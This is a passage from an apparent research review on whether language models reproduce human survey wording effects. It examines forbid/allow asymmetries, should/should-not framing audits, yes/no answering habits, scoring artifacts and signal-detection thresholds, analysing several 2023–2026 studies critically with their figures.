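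Metheney also checked the questions herself, and she and the models agreed about whether a given problem was present around 80 percent of the time. They would have agreed almost 70 percent of the time by chance, because the models raised only about 24 percent of all possible problems and Metheney about 14 percent. The models found roughly two thirds of the problems she found, but about 60 percent of the problems they raised were not among hers. Some of those may be real problems that she missed, but comparing the models with one person can't show which.

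Another common fault was explaining why people might *answer* a question differently instead of why they might *interpret* it differently. For a question about science and technology, one reply was that people who work in technology might view it differently. That is a difference of opinion, which the survey is supposed to measure. These comments tended to come near the end of the list, so the models may have added them to reach five points after running out of real ambiguities.

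The replies date from late 2023, so they are poor evidence of what current models can do. A newer model might make fewer irrelevant suggestions, but the study's more basic limitation would remain. It did not test whether respondents read the questions in the suggested ways, or whether this affected their answers. A researcher could find out by first probing a small random sample of respondents about each suggested reading. For the readings that turned up, the researcher could then give definitions to half of a new sample.

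## Do language models show the same wording effects as people?

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) was the first systematic attempt to repeat survey wording experiments on language models. It tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, which far stronger models have since replaced. Its results are therefore now of historical interest, but its design shows how hard it is to compare models with people.

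The researchers took opinion questions from a Pew Research Center panel and changed them in five ways that survey experiments had linked to shifts in people's answers, such as reversing the order of the options or asking about forbidding instead of allowing. They made 2,578 pairs of questions, 40 of which tested the forbid/allow asymmetry. Many of the others differed only in typing errors or scrambled letters, which the researchers expected people to ignore. Each model answered each version 50 times by choosing a lettered option.

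For the 40 pairs, the score was the percentage of "no" answers to the original question minus the percentage of "yes" answers to the "forbid" version. A positive score means the gap is in the same direction as in people's answers.

| Model | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, three sizes | −60, −55 and −42 |
| Llama 2 chat, three sizes | −7, −7 and +4 (not significant) |
| Solar, a further-trained Llama 2 | +7 (not significant) |
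| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | +9 (not significant) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +25 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a significant gap in the human direction, about as large as Rugg's. But scrambling the letters inside words moved that model's answers to these questions by 23 points. No model matched people on all five kinds of change, and every model reacted to at least some of the typing errors. The chat models, which developers had trained further on human ratings, reacted less to wording changes and more to typing errors than the plain Llama 2 models.

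Two of the comparisons with people are weaker than they look. Tjuatja and colleagues did not test the misspelled questions on people. They relied on research about recognising words with misplaced letters, but someone who can read a scrambled question may still answer it differently. They also counted most models as unlike people because the models' wording effects were unrelated to their uncertainty. But Krosnick and Schuman found no general relation of that kind in people either, across 27 experiments.

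### What the forty pairs changed

The researchers print seven of the 40 pairs, and none of those seven changes only the verb. In their main example, the original asks whether voting is a privilege that the state can limit if citizens don't meet some requirements. The new version asks whether voting is a fundamental right that "should not be forbidden in any way", which adds the idea of a fundamental right and rules out every exception. It also puts "forbidden" after "not", so a person who dislikes forbidding things will tend to say *yes*, which is scored as the opposite of the human effect.

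In other pairs, the two questions differ even more. In one, the first question is whether it is good for American colleges to accept international students, and the second is whether colleges should be forbidden from accepting them. In another, the first is whether advertisers may use facial recognition to see how people respond to displays, and the second is whether to forbid companies from using it to track employees' attendance.

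A careful respondent could doubt that international students are good for colleges and still oppose a ban. Careful reading of a pair like that would produce a large positive gap, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 25-point gap is poor evidence that it shared the human asymmetry. The wordings in the other 33 pairs may be closer to equivalent, but the seven pairs give little reason to expect that.

The large negative gaps are harder to justify. To produce one on the question about colleges, a model must sometimes say both that accepting international students is good and that colleges should be forbidden from doing it. A tendency to pick option A, which was "yes" in these pairs, would explain this, just as undecided people who lean towards yes would reverse the gap in a survey. If a model picks A with probability a whatever the question, its gap is 1 − 2a, so picking A between 71 and 80 percent of the time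 gives gaps from −42 to −60. This tendency would also explain why these models had the largest gaps on the questions they answered most consistently (correlations of −0.71 to −0.79 between uncertainty and the size of the gap), because a model that nearly always picks A is very consistent and has a gap far from zero.

### Agreeing with "should" and "should not"

Two audits from 2026 include a much cleaner change of wording. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford an operation that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with one of four proposals:

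- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

Each model received each version 30 times. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested the same four forms on 23 models and collected 39,975 answers. The audits are not independent evidence because they have the same authors, nearly the same method and many of the same models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek.

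Both audits count a model as endorsing the act if it agrees with "should" or disagrees with "should not". In the audit of 16 models, small models that anyone can download endorsed the act 24 percent of the time with "should" and 77 percent with "should not". The rate rose from 25 to 34 percent for American commercial models and fell from 37 to 21 percent for Chinese ones. In the audit of 23 models, the rate rose from 29 to 80 percent for the small downloadable models and from 25 to 40 percent for the American ones, and fell from 31 to 27 percent for the Chinese ones.

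Rejecting "he should not rob the store" is not the same as supporting the robbery, although these figures count it as support. As Elkins and Chun explain in the smaller audit, a consistent respondent who agrees that he should do it must reject "he should not". But a respondent can reject "he should not" without accepting "he should", because an act can be permissible without being required. The two statements are contraries, as "forbid" and "allow" may be. The larger audit does not make this distinction and describes a model that rejects "should not rob" as effectively endorsing robbery.

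Looking at how often models agreed with each statement avoids the problem:

| Audit | Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models | Small, downloadable | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| 16 models | American commercial | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| 16 models | Chinese | 37% | 79% | 116% |
| 23 models | Small, downloadable | 29% | 20% | 49% |
| 23 models | American commercial | 25% | 60% | 85% |
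| 23 models | Chinese | 31% | 73% | 104% |

The shares of answers accepting "should" and "should not" can add up to less than 100 percent without contradiction, because someone who thinks an act is optional rejects both statements. If they add up to more than 100 percent, some answers must contradict each other. Only the Chinese models have an overall sum above 100 percent, but averages can hide contradictions on single topics. On the medical dilemmas, the commercial models endorsed the act 41 percent of the time with "should" and 7 percent with "should not". They therefore agreed with the "should not" statement 93 percent of the time, and must have accepted both statements at least 34 percent of the time.

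The small models rejected both statements in about half of all cases. Rejecting both would be consistent if the acts were treated as optional, but the models' explanations suggest otherwise. Two people sorted 198 answers by the view expressed in the explanation, and only one answer treated the act as permissible but not required. Of the 102 answers that counted as endorsements, 39 had explanations that did not support the act, including 25 that opposed it. In these cases, "disagree" apparently expressed disapproval of the robbery, although the statement being rejected also opposed the robbery. Some people in the Polish experiments on "forbid" may have made the same mistake.

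The readers judged that the models supported the act 34 percent of the time with "should" and 26 percent with "should not". Chance could easily produce that 8-point difference in such a small sample, and it is far below the small models' 53-point swing. The explanations are imperfect evidence too, because the models had to give their decision first and may have generated reasons to fit it.

The larger audit's main result is an average swing of 0.52, a gap of 52 percentage points in endorsement between the highest and lowest of the four forms. This swing can't be attributed to adding "not" alone, because the two longer forms also bring in the daughter and a condition. A person could reject "he should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store" simply because they want her saved. Picking the highest and lowest of four rates also exaggerates the swing, since chance alone would separate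 them. The smaller audit corrected for this, which lowered its scores by 0.02 to 0.11.

Neither audit put its questions to people. In the larger one, Elkins and Chun warn that people and models may react to framing for very different reasons, but they later describe the models' failures as human-like. We can't tell how human-like those failures are without a split-ballot survey of people on the same 14 dilemmas.

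### A political test in slightly different words

Small changes in many answers can add up when a questionnaire combines them into a single score. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, whose 62 statements place people on economic and social scales from −10 to 10. They also made a paraphrased version by machine-translating the English statements into German and back, which changed 53 of them. Each model answered each version four times.

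Answers to the two versions correlated at 0.92 across the models and statements. Yet the economic scores of four of the five models moved to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

These results are compatible because a correlation doesn't change when all the answers shift by the same amount. The economic score also depends on only 18 of the statements, so those answers can change while most of the others stay the same. This correlation compares *statements*, whereas form-resistant correlations compare people, so a high value means only that a model mostly agreed with the same statements in both versions.

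We can't attribute the whole shift to wording, because the researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions. Some of the smaller shifts may be noise. In the study's noisiest comparison between languages, the difference had a standard deviation of 1.09 points across runs, so the average of four runs has a standard error of about 0.55. A shift of 2.5 points would be hard to explain as noise. Machine translation may also have changed what some statements meant, and nobody tested the paraphrases on people.

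The paraphrase affected comparisons as well as scores. With the official wording, GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, but with the paraphrased versions the difference vanished. Three other models scored clearly further left in Spanish than in English, but only with the paraphrase. A researcher who reported only the difference between languages, expecting it to be less sensitive to wording than the scores, would have reached different conclusions from the two versions.

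### Simulated respondents who match only on average

Some researchers use language models to simulate whole samples of people. They tell the model to answer as, say, a woman in her thirties, and repeat this with many descriptions. Matching human percentages under one wording would be weak grounds for using the simulated sample to test others, because percentages reveal little about how each person's answers fit together. Suppose half of a human sample says yes to two questions and the other half says no to both. A simulated sample in which half say yes only to the first question and half say yes only to the second would have the same percentages, but nobody in it would give the same pair of answers as anyone in the human sample.

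Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for this problem with six models and 100 questions from each of two American surveys. For each real person, they found the simulated person with the most similar set of answers and measured how far apart the two were. They then took the distance for the people hardest to match and divided it by the same distance calculated between samples of real people. A score of 1 means the simulated sample resembles the real one as closely as another human sample would.

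| Sample | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from human percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Answers drawn using human percentages and correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than a method that draws each answer separately and so ignores any relation between a person's answers. The simple methods had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same people they were trying to match. But even after the researchers corrected the models' percentages to match the human ones, the models did worse than the method that used correlations.

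The models did better in some other settings. When the models could see all of a simulated person's earlier answers instead of at most three, one model on each survey did significantly better than the separate draws. Two larger models also did slightly better than them on the election survey. None of the models did as well as the method that used correlations.

Existing checks did not reveal the problem. One compares the relations between questions across demographic groups. The separate draws scored 0.994 on it, and a perfect sample would be expected to score about 0.995. This check can't show whether answers belong together within a person, because shuffling each question's answers among the members of a group doesn't change the score.

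Kumagae and Kaneko did not reword any questions. But Schuman's advice to trust relationships more than percentages depends on real people whose answers are related to one another. A simulated sample that lacks those relationships can't show whether a change of wording would alter them, even if its percentages are right.

Translating a questionnaire can also change simulated answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared two languages and found that answers to the same items correlated at 0.89, but the items' averages differed by 0.26 points on the answer scale, about five times the noise floor.

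### "People do it too"

Many people say no to both "allow" and "forbid", so there is some merit to the argument that a model isn't at fault for doing the same. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that researchers may excuse people's mistakes as lapses that don't reflect their real ability, while expecting near-perfect performance from a model. If we accept that people have good reasons for answering no to both questions, we can't call the same pair of answers brittle just because a model gave them.

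But the argument assumes that similar answers have similar causes. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) compares this assumption to inferring that a digital clock works like a mechanical one because both tell the right time. A model could match a human wording effect because it understands the words as people do, because it imitates what people have written, or by coincidence.

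People and models plausibly share an understanding of "forbid" and "allow". If "allow" suggests approval in ordinary English, a model that has learned English well should pick this up. The best evidence for a shared process comes from comparing people and models on each question separately, because very different processes could produce similar averages. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 46 models on everyday reasoning and found examples where changing one word made both people and models more or less accurate. But any shared process may be pattern matching rather than careful reasoning, as the title suggests.

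Broader comparisons are less encouraging. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects from a survey experiment, but not always their size. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and found that models could show an effect in the same direction as people while making different errors.

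Models could imitate people's responses to wording because they learn from text that people wrote. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, note that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use in their training data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined 32 cognitive biases and traced them mainly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Textbooks also describe Rugg's experiment, so a model might reproduce his result because its training data included a description of it.

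Human-like answers may not require reasoning about the topic. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three models with simple methods that predict a person's answers from how similar the questions' texts are. The models usually did better, but the simple methods matched them in one condition, where 20 percent of the answers were already known.

A model's forbid/allow gap could match people's by coincidence. A model that says no 63 percent of the time, whatever the question, will produce a gap of about 25 points between "allow" and "forbid", the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo's. However, figures in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) suggest that most of five models leaned towards "yes" on a pair of English questions, although Braun reports that all five leaned towards "no". He asked the models whether they agreed with each of 3,394 statements, and also whether they disagreed.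 A consistent model says no to exactly one of the two questions, so half of its answers should be "no". The share was only 35 to 40 percent for four of the models and 51 percent for GPT-4o. A lean towards "yes" would tend to reverse the forbid/allow gap.

A language model could match even a precise numerical pattern in human answers by coincidence. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes one such pattern, which holds closely across 72 sets of human data. When people answer two yes-or-no questions, the share who say yes to one and no to the other is about the same whichever question comes first. In a 1997 Gallup poll on whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest, that share was 22.1 percent in one order and 22.5 percent in the other, although the order changed each man's ratings by 7 or 8 points.

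A very crude process can produce this pattern. Suppose a respondent repeats their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If a and b are the chances of a yes to each question when it comes first, then

Chance of different answers = (1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

Swapping a and b leaves the result unchanged, so the pattern holds exactly. The pattern also holds for a model that says yes to everything. This matters in practice because the small model Kang tested gave almost the same answer every time for 17 of 18 pairs of questions.

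Even if a model shares a human process, its answer may be wrong. A model that misread Roper's double negative as often as people did would match the 1992 poll, but it would also sometimes answer that the Holocaust possibly never happened. Such a model would be useful to a pollster who wants to find confusing questions before a survey, but bad for a student asking about history.

The human result is more useful as evidence about the question. If people also answer two wordings differently, the wordings may not be equivalent, and we have less reason to call a model brittle for doing the same. But some changes don't alter the question's meaning. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The labels carry no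 information about which case is worse, so a model whose judgment depends on them is unreliable even if some people would make the same mistake.

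## When a model's yes changes, has its judgment changed?

A language model that answers "no" to both "Was this act right?" and "Was it wrong?" may have no settled judgment of the act. Or it may have a judgment that its answers don't reveal, because it tends to answer "no" whatever the question. This tendency is an example of an *answering habit*, a preference for an answer word, position or label regardless of the question's content. Holleman found that people can express the same attitude differently when a question uses "forbid" rather than "allow", and researchers have begun to look for the same effect in models.

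### One story, two questions, two readings

For *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models to judge up to 105 short moral stories in six languages, and collected 1.1 million replies. They asked paired questions with opposite terms about each story, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" Other pairs used "oppose" and "support". Each reply had to be a free sentence, a sentence starting with a verdict word, a sentence starting with yes or no, or a letter that stood for a full statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did".

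The researchers then classified many of the replies in two ways. The first was a fixed rule based only on the first word, which counted "yes" as affirming the term in the question and "no" as affirming its opposite. The second used a separate model to read the whole sentence and record which side it took, if any. Because both methods were applied to the same text, any difference in their results comes from the method. People who checked 400 of the model's classifications in four languages agreed with 95.5 percent of them and found none that put a reply on the opposite side from the one it took.

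To separate judgment from habit, the researchers chose one side as a reference, for example that the act was right. Let q_p be the share of clear answers on that side when the question says "right", and q_np the share on that same side when it says "wrong". Then

Judgment: s = (q_p + q_np) / 2

Answering habit: b = (q_p − q_np) / 2

A model that judges the act to be right 70 percent of the time under both wordings has an s of 0.7 and a b of 0. A model that always answers "no" has a q_p of 0 and a q_np of 1, so its s is 0.5 and its b is −0.5.

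The formulas also work on Rugg's figures, with permitting the speeches as the reference side. In the "allow" half, 25 percent were on that side, and in the "forbid" half, 46 percent were:

s = (0.25 + 0.46) / 2 = 0.355

b = (0.25 − 0.46) / 2 = −0.105

For the models, b averaged −0.11 on plain questions, and it was negative for every model in every language.

| Model | b, average over six languages |
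|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.12 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.07 |
| GPT-6 luna | −0.05 |
| GPT-6.1 sol | −0.05 |

The closeness of the models' −0.11 to Rugg's −0.105 does not show that they share the human asymmetry. Because b is half the gap between the wordings, anything that produces a 21-point gap gives −0.105, whether it is a harsh verb, a group of indifferent people or a liking for the word "no". The models' figure is also an average of values that span a nearly fourfold range, and it covers many stories and several pairs of terms.

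The preference for "no" seems specific to the yes/no format. When the models chose between lettered statements, they leaned slightly the other way, towards the statement containing the term in the question (by 0.08 on average, and 0.20 for Mistral). They also slightly preferred whichever statement came second. In Braun's tests of earlier models, replacing lettered answers with yes and no raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 31 to 203 percent in English.

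Despite these habits, each model mostly ranked the stories alike across formats once the researchers averaged over opposite terms. A model's judgments in free sentences and in lettered answers typically correlated at 0.92. Some of that agreement comes from views all the models share, since every model condemns the worst acts and accepts the mildest. Even two different models answering with letters in the same language correlated at 0.81 on average. After the researchers removed the shared views, the typical correlation between free sentences and letters fell to 0.49. A model therefore keeps its broad moral ranking when the format changes, but loses much of what distinguishes it from other models.

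### "Yes" after a negative question

Someone who disagrees with what Finn did can answer the question "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" with either "No, I don't" or "Yes, that's right, I don't". The first-word rule gets the second answer wrong, and models often answer that way. The first word and the full sentence indicated opposite positions in 3.3 percent of replies to plain questions and 31.3 percent of replies to negative ones.

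When a reply's first word conflicts with its sentence, the sentence is usually the better guide. More thorough judge models reread a sample of these conflicts, and their verdicts matched the sentence in 93 to 96 percent of cases after a negative question, but in only about half after a plain one. The first word therefore probably misleads in fewer than 2 percent of replies to plain questions, and the other conflicts recorded there were the original judge's errors.

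The models' judgments hardly changed. When models answered negative questions with a sentence that began with yes or no, the judgments in those sentences typically correlated at 0.94 with those in free sentences. The opening yes or no correlated at only 0.67 with the judgment in its own sentence. A researcher who scored only the first word would have recorded many changes in judgment that didn't occur.

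The meaning of "yes" depends on the exact construction of a negative question, so reversing the score for every negative question would not solve the problem. In English, the first-word rule matched the sentence 99 percent of the time after "Don't you think it was wrong?" but only 22 percent of the time after "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?" After questions like "Wasn't it wrong?", it matched 97 percent of the time in English and 21 percent in Chinese. Linguists usually say that English speakers use "yes" to affirm the term in the question and Japanese speakers use it to confirm the negative, but they have found both uses within one language.

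Similar confusion may have inflated the swings in Elkins and Chun's audits of "should" and "should not", where some explanations opposed an act that the recorded answer seemed to endorse.

### Inconsistency created by the scoring

Scoring can make a model look unreliable even when the questions have correct answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six standard tests, using 12 templates that differed in their instructions and in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model compared Gemma-2's written replies with the correct answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation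 between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

The two methods in this comparison may have measured partly different behaviour, because the original scoring compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the listed options, without using a written reply. A mathematics test gives a cleaner comparison because both methods score written solutions. On that test, a careful rule that recognised equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's, with correlations of 0.96 for both. Fixed rules can therefore work well if they allow for the different ways of writing a correct answer.

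Some real sensitivity to the template remained. For each test, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a very hard science test, the figure was only 52 percent. The models always gave their most likely output, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes.

Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct. That describes the average scores better than the individual answers, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, just as opposite shifts cancel in a split ballot. Perfect agreement, on the other hand, is too strict a measure, because a single differing answer out of 12 rules it out. The researchers' Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.81, which implies that two randomly chosen templates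 would differ on at most about 9 percent of the questions. That is a fairer estimate of how often rewording a prompt would turn a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse.

### Telling cases apart and being ready to say yes

Even a correctly read "no" can have two causes. The model may fail to recognise a case that deserves a "yes", or it may recognise the case but require stronger evidence before saying so. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* using signal-detection theory, a method from the study of perception. *Sensitivity* is how well a model tells cases apart. The *criterion* is how much evidence it needs before it says "yes", like a response threshold in a survey.

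Two models can be about equally accurate but need opposite corrections. On a test of when to call a software tool, two small models had balanced accuracies of 65 and 64 percent. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

Thresholds are hard to compare between models without a common scale of evidence. Dong and colleagues built one from 1,880 questions about physical tools, such as whether using a humidifier is "a wise choice" when a room is very dry. Each question's score is the number of steps the tool moves the situation toward normal. A very dry room is two steps from normal, and a humidifier adds two steps of moisture, so the score is +2. A dangerously wet room is three steps from normal in the other direction, and the same humidifier would make it five, so the score is −2. The correct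 answer is yes whenever the score is above zero.

For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(score − τ)))

where a is sensitivity and τ is the score at which the model would say yes half the time. For Llama-3.3-70B, a was 0.65 and τ was 1.29. The curve gives a 61 percent chance of a yes at a score of +2 and 11 percent at −2. If τ were 0 and a stayed the same, those chances would be 79 and 21 percent. A lower threshold therefore produces more correct yeses and more mistaken ones.

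The researchers tested 44 open models. Among those run without step-by-step reasoning, they could estimate the threshold well for 21, and it was above zero for 18 of these. The median model answered yes to only 47 percent of helpful actions and 15 percent of harmful ones. Within a model family, sensitivity generally rose with size, but the threshold was less predictable. Two versions of Mistral-Small-24B, released five months apart, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10.

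The exact numbers are not very reliable. The models responded to whether a tool helped or harmed but hardly to how much, so a smooth curve describes them only roughly. Nine of the 21 never answered yes at least half the time at any score, so their thresholds are extrapolations. The researchers sensibly rely only on the sign and order of the thresholds. They didn't ask people the same questions, and people might be just as reluctant to call some of these actions wise.

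### A threshold or a preference for "No"

A positive threshold could also come from a bias toward the word "No". To test this, Dong and colleagues asked 16 of the models three reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" A model that acts only on strong evidence should answer "Yes" more often when the question is reversed, whereas one biased toward the word "No" should still answer "No".

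Let d be the threshold on the evidence and n the preference for "No", both measured on the evidence scale. After the researchers recoded the reversed answers so that they too showed willingness to use the tool, the two thresholds were

τ(wise) = d + n

τ(reversed) = d − n

Half the sum of the two thresholds gives d and half their difference gives n, much as Huang, Lu and Cai calculated s and b. For Qwen3.5-9B, the thresholds were 3.37 and about −2.72, so d is 0.32 and n is 3.04. A positive n means a preference for "No", as does a negative b.

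| Model | Yes to "wise choice" | Threshold on the evidence, d | Preference for "No", n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15% | −0.42 | 3.99 |
| GLM-4-32B | 20% | −0.86 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18% | −0.17 | 3.24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15% | 0.32 | 3.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39% | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 30% | 2.44 | −0.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 1.51 | −0.26 |
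| Mistral-Small-24B (older release) | 19% | 3.62 | −0.29 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 48% | 0.62 | −0.30 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 25% | 2.80 | −0.30 |
| Phi-4 | 36% | 2.19 | −0.74 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 21% | 4.55 | −0.90 |
| Gemma-3-27b | 27% | 3.42 | −0.97 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 24% | 4.83 | −1.17 |

Qwen3.5-27B and Mistral-Small-24B both rarely said yes to "wise choice", but for different reasons that the yes rates alone would not reveal. Qwen's low yes rate came almost entirely from a preference for "No", while Mistral's threshold stayed high when the question was reversed.

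Dong and colleagues count the first four models in the table as having a preference for "No" and the other twelve as genuinely cautious. The evidence for some of the twelve is weak. Qwen3-8B's estimated preference is larger than the threshold. None of the three reversed questions gave a usable curve for Qwen3-8B or Phi-3.5-mini, and two of them failed to give one for Gemma-3-12b.

A model can show real caution without writing an answer word. The researchers also tested JEV, a commercial model that returns the probability that a statement is true and writes no text. Its threshold was +1.35, and its estimated preference for "No" was close to zero, as it should be for a model that never writes "Yes" or "No".

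Training can change a model's answers in the same misleading way. Dong and colleagues altered the internal activity of copies of four models to push them towards "yes", then trained the original models to imitate those copies. With the ordinary wording, Qwen3-8B's willingness to use the tools rose by 30 points. With the reversed wordings it *fell* by 11 points, because the model also said yes more often when asked whether using the tool was a mistake. In all four models, most of the change was a stronger preference for "Yes". The two models that the researchers examined more closely also became more willing to act in tests without a yes/no answer, and by more than copies trained only to favour "Yes", so some of their change went beyond that preference.

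### When "no" to both is a sensible answer

These calculations treat the two terms as true opposites. If both can be false, what looks like a habit may be an opinion. Suppose a share P of Rugg's respondents wanted to permit the speeches, and a share M wanted neither permission nor a ban. Then q_p is P and q_np is P + M, so

s = P + M/2

b = −M/2

With P at 0.25 and M at 0.21, s and b are again 0.355 and −0.105. But s now includes half of the middle group among those who want to permit the speeches, and b records that group's opinion as an answering habit. Huang and colleagues themselves call s and b "an operational decomposition, not pure judgment and pure bias".

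Replacing the answer words with letters is one way to tell a middle view from a bias toward the word "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), an earlier study by the same lead author, asked ten models whether they approved of a course of action in moral dilemmas and whether they opposed it. In some versions, the models answered with a letter, such as A for yes and B for no, and the study varied which letter meant which. A model that neither approves nor opposes should pick the letter for "no" on both questions.

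With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 91-point gap between "approve" and "oppose", compared with 21 points in Rugg's experiment. Huang traced 70 of the 91 points to the word "no" and 21 to the order of "yes" and "no" in the question. When letters replaced "yes" and "no" as the answer options, the model no longer leaned towards rejecting both questions, so a middle view can't explain the gap.

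GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite pattern. Its gap was 8 points when the answers were yes and no, too small to distinguish from zero, but when the answers were letters it leaned 42 points towards accepting both "approve" and "oppose". A middle view can't explain that either, because nobody can consistently approve and oppose the same act. When Huang replaced the whole question instead of one verb, the lean shrank to between 7 and 13 points and was no longer clearly different from zero. A large inconsistency can therefore depend on how the researcher reverses the question.

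The four models with a strong preference for "No" may have considered many of the actions in the tool questions neither wise nor a mistake, but that would not fully explain their answers unless the scoring rule misjudged many of the actions it counted as harmful. It counted the actions in 37.5 percent of the questions as making things worse. With one exception, these models said yes to at most 26 percent of the reversed questions. Even if every yes was about a harmful action, the models failed to object to at least three in ten of the harmful actions.

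A middle view may explain more of the average b of −0.11 in the moral stories. A person can find an act acceptable without calling it right, or decline to support it without opposing it. In the newer study by Huang and colleagues, b was more negative for acceptable acts than for clear violations, with contested acts in between. A general bias toward "no" should have the most effect on contested acts, since Huang's earlier study found the largest wording effects where a model was nearly undecided. The observed pattern suggests that some of the "no" answers were reasonable, although nobody has tested this directly. Only 85 percent of free-sentence answers were clearly on one side, compared with 99 percent of yes/no answers, so a yes/no question may also force a model to take a side when it would otherwise qualify its judgment.

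Huang acknowledges that forced yes/no answers cannot fully distinguish neutrality, a threshold, a different interpretation and inconsistency. His evidence against neutrality is an experiment in which models stated their decisions in their own words. Two judge models found the same clear choice in 97.5 percent of 23,035 replies, and these choices agreed well with separate ratings of the options (a typical correlation of 0.87). The method avoids the answer words, but one of its prompts began "You must decide" and asked what the model would do. People can choose a course of action without approving of it, so clear choices are weak evidence that a model has no middle view.

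Offering a third answer is a more direct test. On the questions about calling a software tool, JEV leaned strongly towards acting when it only had to judge a statement, with a criterion of −1.15 on a scale where 0 is neutral. When it could call the tool, ask for more information or decline, its criterion was +0.02, because it chose to ask in most of the cases where it should not have called the tool.

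## How can a test tell an ambiguous question from a brittle model?

A model that says no both to allowing a march and to forbidding it may have read the two questions differently, or it may be brittle. It may also lean towards the word "no", or have no settled view of the march. One pair of answers fits all four explanations, but they predict different results when a tester repeats the question, rewords it or spells out what it means:

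| Cause | Same wording repeated | Different wordings | Different wordings, reading fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Answers mostly agree, or vary with the reading | Disagree | Agree within each reading, differ between readings |
| Brittleness | Mostly agree | Disagree | Still disagree |
| Answering habit | Mostly agree | Answer words conflict, stated judgments agree | Answer words still conflict |
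| No settled view | Often disagree | Disagree about as often as repeats do | Repeats still disagree |

Survey researchers developed most of the methods needed to fill in these columns, but the methods need some changes before they work on models.

### Writing the wordings

The tester first needs wordings that ask the same thing. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, count a rewording as meaning-preserving if it leaves the mix of likely readings roughly unchanged. But ambiguity alone produces a gap between the answers to two wordings only when the new wording makes one reading more prominent, and this standard excludes such rewordings. A better standard for this test is that both wordings allow the same readings and that, under any one reading, the answer to one wording determines the answer to the other.

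A change to a question is easier to check when the question has a known answer. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, accepted a change if it kept the expected answer and removed nothing needed to find it. A judge model checked samples of every kind of change, and three experts checked the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words. In 99.8 percent of the cases, the changed question kept all the crucial information. Opinion questions have no expected answer, so people have to compare what the original and changed wordings mean.

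When a language model rewords an ambiguous question, the new wording may allow only one of the original's meanings. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, tried to detect ambiguous questions by measuring how much a model's answers varied when they changed the question slightly. They scored the method by the chance that a random ambiguous question showed more variation than a random clear one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one set of questions about pictures, changing only a few words gave a score of 0.71, while paraphrases written by a model gave 0.64. With the paraphrases, answers to the ambiguous questions varied less than when the researchers repeated the original wording.

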